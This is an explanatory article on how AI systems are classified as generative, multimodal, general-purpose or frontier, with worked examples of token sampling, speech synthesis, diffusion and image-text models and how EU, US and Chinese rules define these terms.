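# Generative, multimodal and frontier AI: how systems are classified, and why the most capable models get separate safety rules

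## Models, systems and the four labels

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a broad name for machines that perform tasks which typically require human intelligence, such as translating a letter or recognising a face. People commonly sort it using four labels. Generative AI produces new content. Multimodal AI works with more than one kind of data, such as text and images. General-purpose AI can do many different tasks, and frontier AI is the most capable AI at a given time. People often use these labels interchangeably, partly because the best-known products, chatbots such as ChatGPT, fit all or most of them. But the differences matter legally in the European Union. Under its AI Act, in force since August 2024, companies that develop general-purpose models have certain duties, and companies that develop the most capable ones have more.

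### Models and systems

Nearly every AI product today is built around a model, a trained mathematical function that turns an input into an output. The whole product, including its interface, filters and tools, is the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses GPT-5 as its example of a model and ChatGPT as its example of a system. ChatGPT combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, web access and connections to other applications.

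The EU AI Act contains the same distinction. According to recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A single product can therefore fall under both the rules for models and the rules for systems. The European Commission applies this reasoning to AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals by taking actions such as browsing the web. An agent usually has a general-purpose model and an interface, so both sets of rules apply.

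The exact boundary of the model is harder to settle. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched the academic literature and more than 80 policy and standards documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, with some double counting in both figures. They propose that the model includes only its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture, which specifies how to compute with them.

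They then applied this to a chatbot. The parameters belong to the model. The user's question is not part of the model, since it only passes through, and neither are the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce an answer. The system prompt, a set of developer instructions that accompanies the user's messages, can greatly change a chatbot's behaviour, but it belongs to the system because it contains no parameters.

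Courts and regulators have already dealt with the distinction between models and systems. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the system's developer rather than the underlying model because system-level components had elicited the obscene replies. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5, the model then behind the product. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but any personal data the model had absorbed may have remained in its parameters.

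Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, made the distinction part of its defence, arguing that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database of faces. Clearview kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute that outcome mainly to differences in privacy law, so the case is better evidence that lawyers will argue over definitions than that definitions decide disputes.

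### Training and use

A simple spam filter might add 2 points to an email's score each time the word "prize" appears and subtract 1 each time "meeting" appears. The 2 and the −1 are the filter's parameters, which many researchers also call weights. Modern language models have vastly more. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) report that OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2.

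A computer sets these numbers automatically during training. It runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the right one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. In the tiny spam filter, the score for "prize" might start at 0 and move towards 2 over thousands of emails that people have marked as spam or not.

Language models mostly start by learning to predict a missing or following word, such as the gap in "I like ___ sprouts", an example from Bommasani and colleagues. The original text supplies the answer, so nobody has to mark the predictions by hand and developers can train on enormous amounts of writing from the internet. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second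 stage, post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples or with rewards for the outputs they want.

Engineers call the use of a trained model inference. When someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip, for example, the model computes an itinerary from parameters that normally stay fixed during the process. The amount of computing done during inference has begun to matter. In 2025, developers got more of their improvements from post-training and from letting models work through intermediate steps before answering, and less from making models larger.

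Four units come up whenever people measure or compare models, the parameter being one. The others are these:

- **Token:** a unit into which software cuts text, sound or images so that a model can process them. For text, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, describe it as "a word or part of a word", so "unhelpful" might become "un" and "helpful".
- **Modality:** a kind of data. A photograph and its caption are two modalities, while a letter and a piece of computer code both count as text. Robotic actions also qualify in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda linked to an international meeting in May 2026.
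- **FLOP:** a floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying 1.5 by 2.3. The similar-looking FLOPS usually means operations per second, a speed and not a total.

The biggest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A single chip performing 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, so developers use thousands of chips in parallel.

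### Four separate questions

Six systems make useful test cases for the labels, because they do such different things:

- A spam filter reads incoming email and sorts each message into "spam" or "not spam".
- A text-to-speech system reads written sentences aloud in a synthetic voice.
- A speech transcriber turns a recording of someone talking into written text.
- An image generator makes a picture from a written description.
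- One chatbot runs on Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download.
- Another chatbot runs on one of the leading models of late 2026.

Each label asks something different about a system or the model inside it.

| Label | Question | A clear yes | A clear no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | Does it produce new content? | A program that creates portraits of people who do not exist | A bank's model for predicting loan defaults |
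| Multimodal | Does it handle more than one kind of data? | A model that answers written questions about photographs | A model that reads and writes only text |
| General-purpose | Can it do many different tasks? | A model that translates, summarises and writes code | A chess program |
| Frontier | Is it among the most capable general-purpose models of its time? | GPT-4 at its release in March 2023 | GPT-4 in late 2026 |

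A system can fit none of the four labels. The Ada Lovelace Institute's explainer *What is a foundation model?* (2023) gives a bank's model as an example of narrow AI. The model uses figures about an applicant to predict the risk of default, but it could not hold a conversation with a customer. Other systems fit only some of the labels. The same explainer describes StyleGAN, a program from the chip company Nvidia that produces photorealistic faces, as generative AI for one specific use.

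Text-to-speech is similar. It produces a new recording, so the system can be generative. But a system that only reads aloud cannot answer a question about what it has read, and a more natural voice would not bring it closer to the most capable general-purpose models. A leading chatbot usually fits all four labels. It writes new text, accepts photographs as well as typing, moves from translation to programming within one conversation, and runs on one of the most capable models of its generation. A developer could, however, build a leading model that handles only text, and that model would not be multimodal.

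The questions are not fully independent. Policy writers use "frontier" only for general-purpose models, and Anderljung and colleagues leave out narrow models even when they are dangerous. They cite a drug-discovery system that identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, when researchers used it to search for the most toxic molecules it could find. Anderljung and colleagues think more targeted regulation may suit such tools better.

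A model and the system around it can also have different labels. If a developer connects a text-only model to a separate speech transcriber, people can talk to the product, but the main model receives only text.

### Where the words came from

Generative tools predate both the current excitement about them and the terms for broad, adaptable models. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that generative adversarial networks, the technique behind many photo filters and deepfakes, have been in use since 2014.

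In 2021 Bommasani and many colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many different tasks. They rejected "general-purpose model" because it did not convey that such a model is unfinished and serves as a base for others to build on. They thought "language model" was too narrow because researchers were already applying the same methods to images and protein sequences.

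European legislators adopted the term "general-purpose AI model", which is close to the phrase the Stanford group rejected. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues describe how this happened in a history of AI definitions for Aspen Digital. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022, had no single purpose to sort by. The European Parliament wanted public disclosures for all foundation models. The Council, representing member governments, preferred self-regulation through a code of conduct because it feared holding back young European firms. The Commission proposed heavier burdens for models with high-impact capabilities, and the final text has such tiers, with general-purpose AI models as the basic category.

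The term "frontier AI" took hold in 2023. In July, Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. They avoided the term "general-purpose AI" so that readers would not confuse their narrower class with the EU's. They also conceded that their definition was too imprecise for regulation. That same month, the Ada Lovelace Institute observed that there was no agreed way to measure whether a model belonged at the frontier, and that models would lose the label as better ones arrived. The British government nevertheless made frontier models the focus of its AI Safety Summit later that year.

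### When a law uses the word

Using these words loosely is mostly harmless until one of them is written into a statute, where its definition determines who has to comply. A company whose only product generates faces might take "generative" to mean "general-purpose" and start preparing the technical documentation, copyright policy and public summary of training content that the EU requires for general-purpose models. A company that trains its own general-purpose model but thinks of itself as selling an app might overlook the duties that apply to the model.

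Expert usage does not necessarily settle such cases. In *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a 2023 review covering 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, Maas notes that courts in many countries read legal terms according to their ordinary meaning. A judge might therefore understand "frontier AI" differently from the researchers who popularised it. Specialists also use some phrases in conflicting ways. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, "systemic risk" means a risk that results from widespread use of AI across society, such as job losses, whereas in the EU AI Act it means a risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

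A precise definition can also stop serving its purpose. Maas's example is American export control in the 1990s, when officials defined a "high-performance computer" as one that exceeded 195 million theoretical operations per second. As computers got faster, officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective at keeping computing power from the country's adversaries.

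## How to tell whether a system is generative

A system is generative if it produces new content, which is usually clear from its output. Systems that produce text or sound but add little new content, such as speech transcribers, are harder to classify, as are language models that developers use only for sorting.

### Predicting a label and producing content

Every AI system turns inputs into outputs, of which the EU AI Act names four kinds: predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. Privacy World's *The ReAIlity of What an AI System Is* (2025), a legal commentary, describes predictions as estimates of unknown values and content as new material such as text or images. A trained email filter makes predictions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) gives it as an example of a system that learns from labelled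 data. A filter that only followed rules written by people would not count as AI.

Statisticians describe the difference with probabilities. A predictive model estimates p(y | x), the probability of a label y given an input x. In the small spam filter described earlier, an email with "prize" twice (2 points each) and "meeting" once (minus 1) scores 3. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^−3), turns that score into a probability of about 0.95 that the email is spam. The filter could not write an email, because its two parameters only record how "prize" and "meeting" affect the score.

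A generative model estimates p(x), a probability distribution over all possible content of a given kind, such as emails, images or recordings. A computer can then sample from the distribution, drawing examples at random so that probable ones come up more often than improbable ones. A model trained on office emails would give "See you at the meeting on Tuesday" a far higher probability than the same words in reverse order, and a sample from it could easily be an email that nobody has ever sent. If the user supplies a prompt, the model uses p(x | prompt), the probability of each piece of content given that prompt.

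Both p(x | prompt) and p(y | x) are probabilities of an output given an input, but in practice they differ in the range of possible outputs. The spam filter chooses between two labels. Llama 3.1, the model behind one of the example chatbots, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are more than 10^510 possible replies of 100 tokens. That is too many to list as options, so the model has to build each reply one token at a time.

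The statistical meaning of "generative" is wider than the everyday one. Many early spam filters used a method called naive Bayes, which estimates how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary mail, then uses those frequencies to calculate the probability that a given email is spam. Statisticians call this a generative classifier because it models the words as well as the label. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compared it with logistic regression, which estimates the label directly. Naive Bayes needed fewer examples to get near its best performance, but logistic regression made fewer errors once it had enough data. Someone could in principle produce a jumbled email by drawing random words from a naive Bayes filter, but the filter's users never see one, so the product is not generative in the everyday sense.

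### How official definitions differ

The mathematical distinction helps people who build models. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* points out that definitions can also be used to study AI's effects or to regulate it. Official definitions of generative AI mostly describe outputs rather than probabilities.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, describes generative AI as machine learning that can create new content. It stresses that the content is new. For example, a model trained on pictures of cats can produce cats that appear in none of those pictures.

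American definitions put more weight on resemblance to the input data. The generative AI volume of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), published by the US standards agency NIST, takes its wording from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. The order describes generative models as those that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to produce "derived synthetic content". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST's glossary still has the same wording under *generative artificial intelligence*.

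"Input data" could mean either the examples a developer trains on or the prompt a user types. California's legislature removed this ambiguity in section 3110 of the state's Civil Code, where the content has to emulate the system's training data. The state's AI Transparency Act, which FindLaw reproduces, has nearly identical wording.

The two approaches rarely lead to different answers, but they could for a program that learned to compose melodies purely by trial and error against a scoring rule, without being trained on any existing music. The program would create new content in the OECD's sense, but it is doubtful that it would emulate its training data, since it had no melodies to emulate.

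NIST accepts that some generative AI does not come from foundation models (the broadly trained, adaptable models described earlier), but its guidance generally covers only generative foundation models. A system that only reads text aloud can therefore fit the definition of generative AI but fall outside the guidance.

The EU AI Act does not formally define generative AI, but Article 50(2) applies to AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text and requires their providers to mark the output as artificial. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) cover both single-purpose and general-purpose tools. They also cover content that mixes human and machine work, and existing material that AI has significantly altered, such as a photograph with a person removed.

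In other respects the European category is narrower than ordinary usage. The European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists source code among the outputs that need no marking, although most people would call a coding assistant generative. The guidelines also leave out an AI agent's web requests and a model's intermediate reasoning.

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI services define the technology as models and related techniques that can generate content such as text, images, audio or video. They do not require the content to be original or to resemble the training data. China's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) are more specific and list text-to-speech, voice conversion, question-and-answer dialogue, music generation, and image enhancement and restoration.

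The rules differ on tools that sharpen old photographs. The Chinese list includes them, while the European Commission treats sharpening and noise reduction as standard editing that needs no mark. The definitions mostly agree on text-to-speech, chatbots and image generators. For other products, a workable test is whether people receive content that the model has composed, as opposed to a label, a ranking or a copy of existing material.

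### How a chatbot writes

A chatbot writes its replies one token at a time. Software first cuts the conversation into tokens and replaces each with a number from the model's vocabulary. The model then scores every token in the vocabulary by how likely it is to come next.

Suppose the text so far is "The soup was" and the vocabulary has only three words. The model gives "hot" a score of 2, "cold" a score of 1 and "salty" a score of 0. To turn these into probabilities, the software raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. It then divides each result by their total, 11.11, which gives probabilities of about 0.67 for "hot", 0.24 for "cold" and 0.09 for "salty".

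Next, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.67 selects "hot", one from 0.67 to 0.91 selects "cold", and anything higher selects "salty". A draw of 0.80 therefore continues the sentence with "cold", even though "hot" was more likely.

Developers can adjust how random these choices are with a setting called temperature. The software divides every score by the temperature before it computes the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores double to 4, 2 and 0, which makes the top-scoring word more likely. At 2, the original scores halve and the probabilities move closer together.

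| Next word | Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| cold | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| salty | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

(Rounding makes some columns add up to slightly more than 1.) At temperature 0.5, the same draw of 0.80 would select "hot".

The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer version. It repeats this until the model produces a marker that ends the reply. A 300-token answer therefore takes about 300 runs, each of which depends on the tokens already chosen.

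Each round of text generation resembles classification, since the model assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible tokens. The model produces new content by repeating this step. It can do so without randomness. If a developer sets the system to pick the highest-scoring token every time, it will still write an essay, though it will tend to write the same one for the same prompt.

A language model writes by producing likely continuations of text, so it can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. NIST calls such errors confabulations and treats them as a natural result of how generative models work. In one of its examples, a summary of a patient's records contains invented details and leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

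A model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant. Given the question "What is the capital of Peru?", it might continue with a second quiz question, because online quizzes often list questions one after another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and they adjusted the language model to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

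The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version given additional training to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The trained version still produced text one token at a time, but the training had changed the probabilities, so a direct answer became much more likely than another quiz question.

### How text-to-speech works

A text-to-speech system must work out how a sentence should sound before it can produce audio. It usually starts by writing out abbreviations, numbers and symbols as words, so "Dr Lee lives at 12 Park Dr" becomes "Doctor Lee lives at twelve Park Drive", and "£3.50" becomes "three pounds fifty". Many systems then convert the words into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, which settles whether "read" rhymes with "seed" or "bed". Others feed letters or text tokens directly to the model, which infers the pronunciation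 from context.

Digital audio is a long series of air pressure measurements, called samples, and speech systems commonly use 24,000 of them a second. Predicting each sample separately is slow, so developers usually have the model predict a more compact description of the sound and then convert that into a waveform.

One option is a spectrogram, which records a sound's energy at different pitches over time. In *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (2018), Shen, Pang and colleagues used spectrograms with 80 snapshots a second, each containing 80 values. Another network turned the snapshots into audible speech.

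Another option is to use tokens from an audio codec, a program that compresses sound and reconstructs it. *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, 2022) describes one such codec, EnCodec. In one common configuration, EnCodec represents each second of sound as 75 frames of eight tokens each. The first token in a frame roughly approximates the sound, and each of the other seven corrects some of the remaining error.

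| Form of the sound | Values per second | Values in a ten-second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 24,000 | 240,000 |
| Spectrogram | 6,400 | 64,000 |
| Codec tokens | 600 | 6,000 |

Comparing these counts understates the saving in storage. Each EnCodec token selects one of 1,024 entries, which takes 10 bits, so the 600 tokens for one second of audio take 6,000 bits. The uncompressed waveform, at 16 bits per sample, takes 384,000 bits per second, 64 times as many.

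Codec tokens also let developers generate speech much as a chatbot generates text. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen et al., 2023) describes one such system, Microsoft's VALL-E, which was trained on 60,000 hours of English speech. The model receives the phonemes of a sentence and predicts matching audio tokens, which the codec's decoder turns into a waveform. For a ten-second sentence, VALL-E first predicts the first token of each of the 750 frames, one after another. It then fills in the remaining seven layers, one per pass over the whole sentence.

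The same design lets a few seconds of recording set the voice. A three-second sample becomes 1,800 codec tokens, which the system places before the speech it generates. The speaker rarely changes partway through a training recording, so the most probable continuation is in the same voice. Wang and colleagues found that the system could also carry over the speaker's emotion and the acoustics of the room. The sample works much like the opening lines of a text prompt, and the model's parameters stay fixed.

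*Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier method, in which a separate network reduces the sample to a short list of numbers that characterise the voice. The speech model then receives that list along with the text. In both methods, most of the knowledge of how people speak comes from the training data, and the short sample only has to indicate which kind of voice to produce.

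Speech synthesis became generative in the modern sense with *WaveNet* (van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2016). Many earlier systems joined recorded fragments of speech. WaveNet generated the waveform one sample at a time, with 16,000 samples for each second of audio, by assigning probabilities to 256 possible values and drawing one. American English listeners rated its speech 4.21 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.86 for a system that joined fragments and 4.55 for real recordings. That closed about half the gap, but generating the samples in sequence was very slow. Systems that predicted spectrograms came next, followed by codec language models such as VALL-E.

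More recent systems combine several of these ideas. The *VibeVoice Technical Report* (2025), by Peng, Yu and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a system that uses only 7.5 frames for each second of speech. A language model processes the script and voice samples and predicts what should come next, and a small diffusion model, a type better known for generating images, fills in the acoustic detail of each frame. The system can produce up to 90 minutes of conversation with up to four speakers. At 7.5 frames a second, 90 minutes takes 40,500 frames, which fits within the 64,000 tokens the model can handle at once. At 600 codec tokens a second, the same recording would take more than 3.2 million tokens.

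### How an image generator makes a picture

Many image generators use diffusion, which starts with random noise and gradually removes it. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) describes a version in which developers add noise to training images at up to 1,000 different strengths and train a network to estimate the noise in each one. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the estimated noise until an image remains. If the user enters a prompt such as "a red bicycle in the snow", another network converts the words into numbers that guide every step. The same prompt produces a different picture when the starting noise changes. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues greatly reduced the computation needed by running the process on a compressed version of the picture (*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion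 Models*, 2022). Stable Diffusion, which uses their method, compresses a 512-by-512-pixel colour image from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. By contrast, OpenAI describes the image generator it added to GPT-4o in 2025 as autoregressive, which means that it builds a picture in sequence, as a chatbot builds a sentence.

### Borderline cases

**Joined recordings.** A railway announcement may consist of three stored clips: "the train to", "Leeds" and "is delayed". More elaborate systems store hours of speech in small fragments. *Unit selection in a concatenative speech synthesis system using a large speech database* (Hunt and Black, 1996) describes a system that scores how poorly each fragment matches the desired sound and how noticeable each join would be. It then searches for the sequence with the lowest total score.

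A speech system that joins recorded fragments can produce a sentence that nobody ever recorded, which is a reason to call it generative. But it has no probability distribution over sounds to sample from, and apart from some smoothing at the joins, it can only replay what is in its database. The European Commission excludes systems that merely arrange existing content, such as playlist generators, but it wants realistic speech in a specific person's voice to be marked. A fragment-based voice modelled on a real actor could arguably be included or excluded. The railway announcement is much easier to classify, because calling it generative would make the term too broad.

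**Transcription.** A transcriber produces new text, but the speaker has already determined what that text should be. Some transcribers label each short slice of sound with a letter or a blank and then merge the repeats, which is close to ordinary classification. OpenAI's Whisper, described in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), generates its transcript token by token, like a chatbot working from a recording.

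Whisper can therefore produce words that nobody spoke. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found that about 1% of the transcripts tested contained whole invented phrases or sentences, some of them describing violence. This is a good reason for risk assessors to treat such a transcriber as containing a generative model, but it matters less for classifying the product, because an invented sentence is a malfunction. The European Commission counts transcribing a conversation as a minor alteration that needs no marking, since an accurate transcript leaves the meaning unchanged.

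A modern translation engine is technically generative because it chooses new words for every sentence. Its technology is also very close to a chatbot's. *Attention Is All You Need* by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, as a translation system.

The legal answer has been less stable. In an analysis on Conventus Law, lawyers from Bird & Bird read the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 as covering single-purpose translation engines. The final version, published in July, lists AI-generated translations among the exceptions to the duty to mark content, though the Commission still describes them as AI-generated.

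A page of search results can combine generative and non-generative features. Ranking links to existing websites or copying a sentence from one of them creates no new content, but combining information from several sites in a newly worded paragraph does. The Commission draws a similar distinction. Selecting or ranking existing material falls outside the marking duty, as does extracting data for internal analysis, but summaries count as a change of meaning and need a mark.

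A developer can use a language model as a classifier, for example by giving a chatbot's underlying model an email and asking for one word, "spam" or "not". The software might compare the model's scores for those two tokens without generating any text. The model is still generative in the technical sense and could write a poem in another product. But the system estimates p(y | x), the probability of each label given the email, and outputs a label, as a two-parameter spam filter does. The European marking duty does not cover single words or anti-spam signals that pass between machines without anyone seeing them.

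A message filter becomes generative if the developer has it also write a paragraph telling the user why a message was blocked, because the product then delivers new text. The model may be the same in both versions, so the label depends on how the system uses it.

### Verdicts for the six examples

The two chatbots get the same verdict, even though one runs on a much stronger model, because the quality of the output doesn't affect the result. Even a clumsy poem is new content. The last column of the table gives, for each product, a change that would reverse the verdict or make it uncertain.

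| System | Generative? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | No | Writing explanations for the user |
| Text-to-speech system | Yes, if a model synthesises the sound | Playing back a fixed set of recordings |
| Speech transcriber | Borderline, but usually no | Summarising the conversation as well |
| Image generator | Yes | Retrieving existing pictures from a library |
| Chatbot on Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | Choosing only from prepared answers |
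| Chatbot on a leading model of late 2026 | Yes | Using the model only to route messages |

Many products do several of these things at once. Meeting software, for example, might transcribe a discussion, correct the punctuation and write a summary. The summary makes the product generative and needs a mark, but the European Commission does not extend the marking duty to the transcript.

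## How to tell whether a model is multimodal

Some definitions count a model as multimodal if it handles more than one kind of data. A meeting transcription tool qualifies because it takes in sound and produces text. Other definitions require a model to accept several kinds of input, or to combine them internally. A chatbot that answers questions about photographs is multimodal under all of these definitions, but models for text-to-speech, transcription and image generation are multimodal only under some.

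### Competing definitions

The broadest definition covers any model that works with more than one kind of data, as input or output. State Library Victoria's glossary entry *Multimodal Models* includes models that generate an image from text. By this standard, text-to-speech and transcription models are also multimodal, because they turn one kind of data into another.

Other definitions are based on inputs. Stanford HAI's *What is Multimodal AI?* contrasts multimodal systems with traditional models that "work with only one type of input". Under this definition, a text-to-speech system that receives only text would not be multimodal, nor would a transcriber that receives only recordings or an image generator that receives only written prompts. Small features can change the classification. VALL-E, the Microsoft speech system described earlier, takes a voice sample along with the text, so it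 has two kinds of input. Many image generators accept a photograph to edit, and Whisper accepts an optional text prompt, which can supply the spelling of unusual names.

The strictest definition concerns what happens inside the model. According to the University of Edinburgh's *British Sign Language Glossaries of Curriculum Terms*, a multimodal model learns patterns from each kind of data and connects them, so that it can do tasks that need several sources. *Foundations and Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2022) similarly describes the field as the study of "heterogeneous" and "interconnected" modalities. In what researchers often call a joint representation, the model's internal numbers for a picture of a dog and for the word "dog" are related, so information from one can affect how the model processes the other.

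VALL-E also meets this definition, since it processes phonemes and audio tokens in a single sequence. Whisper and Stable Diffusion are borderline cases because their two kinds of data interact but are mostly processed separately. Whisper encodes the recording with one network and writes the transcript with another, which uses the encoded sound to produce each token. Stable Diffusion also has a separate network for the prompt.

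People also disagree about what a modality is. *What is Multimodality?* (Parcalabescu, Trost and Frank, 2021) compares a sentence in a text file with a screenshot of the same sentence. A definition based on the human senses treats them as one modality because a person reads both by sight, while a definition based on encoding treats them as two because a computer needs very different software to read each. But the encoding definition would also make a PNG and a JPEG of the same photograph different modalities, which seems wrong.

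One way to tell is to look at the model's task. A task is multimodal if its inputs or outputs have different representations, or consist of different basic units of information, when they enter or leave the model. If other software has already converted speech into text, the model that receives the transcript is working only with text.

For most practical purposes, listing a model's inputs and outputs, as in "text and images in, text out", is more useful than calling it "multimodal". The list avoids the dispute over definitions, and it distinguishes a text-to-speech system from a chatbot that can analyse a photograph, both of which are multimodal under the broadest definition.

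### How models combine images and text

A model can only process numbers, so a picture has to become a series of numerical tokens. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into small squares called patches. If the picture is 224 by 224 pixels and each patch is 16 by 16, there are 224 / 16 = 14 patches along each side and 14 × 14 = 196 in total. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The model multiplies those numbers by a learned table of parameters to get one token per patch.

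Image tokens are lists of numbers that can take any value, whereas text tokens come from a fixed vocabulary. The number of image tokens grows quickly with the size of the picture. Doubling the width and height from 224 to 448 pixels quadruples the number of tokens, from 196 to 784. This is one reason developers often shrink large images before processing them.

One way to relate pictures to text is to train a separate encoder for each. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures paired with text from the internet. One encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another turns its caption into a list of the same length. Contrastive training moves the lists closer together when the picture and caption match, and further apart when they don't.

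In a batch of N pictures and N captions, let s_ij be the similarity score between picture i and caption j. The loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is as follows for picture i:

loss_i = −ln( e^(s_ii) / (e^(s_i1) + e^(s_i2) + … + e^(s_iN)) )

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption. Suppose a batch contains a photo of a dog, a photo of a car and their two captions. Before training, all four scores might be 0. The correct caption for each photo then has a probability of 0.5, and the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If training raises the scores of the matching pairs to 2 and leaves the others at 0, the probability becomes 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or about 0.88, and the loss falls to about 0.13. CLIP also calculates the loss in the other direction, from captions to pictures, and averages the two. Its batches contained 32,768 pairs, so the model compared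 each picture with its correct caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

After this training, software can use CLIP to classify a new photo by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a car". CLIP is multimodal but not generative, because it cannot write a caption.

Developers can attach an image encoder to a language model so that it can give written answers about pictures. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA, which combines CLIP's image encoder with an existing language model, Vicuna. A small connecting layer converts the encoder's output into tokens of the size Vicuna uses for words. The researchers first trained only this layer, on about 595,000 captioned pictures, and then trained the layer and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about pictures. When someone asks LLaVA about a photo, the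 language model receives the picture's tokens and the question as one sequence and writes an answer.

This method requires relatively little training because it reuses two trained models. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers report trying a version of it with Llama 3, attaching encoders for images, video and speech. But the Llama 3.1 405B model that Meta released accepts only text.

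A third method is to train one model on text and image tokens together from the start. *Chameleon* (2024), a paper from Meta, describes a model that represents a 512-by-512-pixel picture as 1,024 tokens, each chosen from a fixed list of 8,192, so the model can predict them exactly as it predicts words. It can write a paragraph, produce a picture and then continue writing. Meta's researchers had to change the standard design because training on mixed data tended to become unstable. Meta then released a version that accepts pictures and text but produces only text, so a released model may produce fewer kinds of output than its design allows.

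### Two kinds of voice assistant

A developer can build a voice assistant from three models. A transcriber turns the user's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech generator turns the reply into audio. The developer can instead use a single model that receives and produces audio tokens directly.

The chain loses whatever the transcript leaves out. A customer whose parcel has failed to arrive for the third time might say "That's just great". A satisfied customer could use the same words, so the language model has no evidence of the sarcasm unless earlier messages supply it. The transcript may also omit a long pause before "yes", a laugh, or a second voice in the background. The spoken reply is affected too, because the speech generator usually receives only the written answer and has to choose a tone without information about how the user sounded.

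The chain can also be slow. OpenAI's announcement *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) gives an average delay of 5.4 seconds for the company's earlier three-model voice mode with GPT-4, and 0.32 seconds for GPT-4o, which handles audio directly. The assistant also added emotion to its voice on request in the launch demonstration, according to KVIA's *OpenAI launches GPTo, improving ChatGPT's text, visual and audio capabilities* (2024). ByteDance's cloud company, Volcano Engine, claims that SeedRealtime 1.0, its single model for video and voice calls, avoids the delay and information loss of a chain, according to Chinaz's *AI日报*, a Chinese news digest.

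Chains still have advantages. A developer can replace the transcriber without retraining the language model, and can filter or store the text between the stages. The transcriber can also pass on labels such as "laughs" or "speaker 2", which recovers some of the lost information. Parcalabescu and colleagues point out that how much such a loss matters depends on the task. It matters far more when someone calls a crisis line than when someone orders a pizza.

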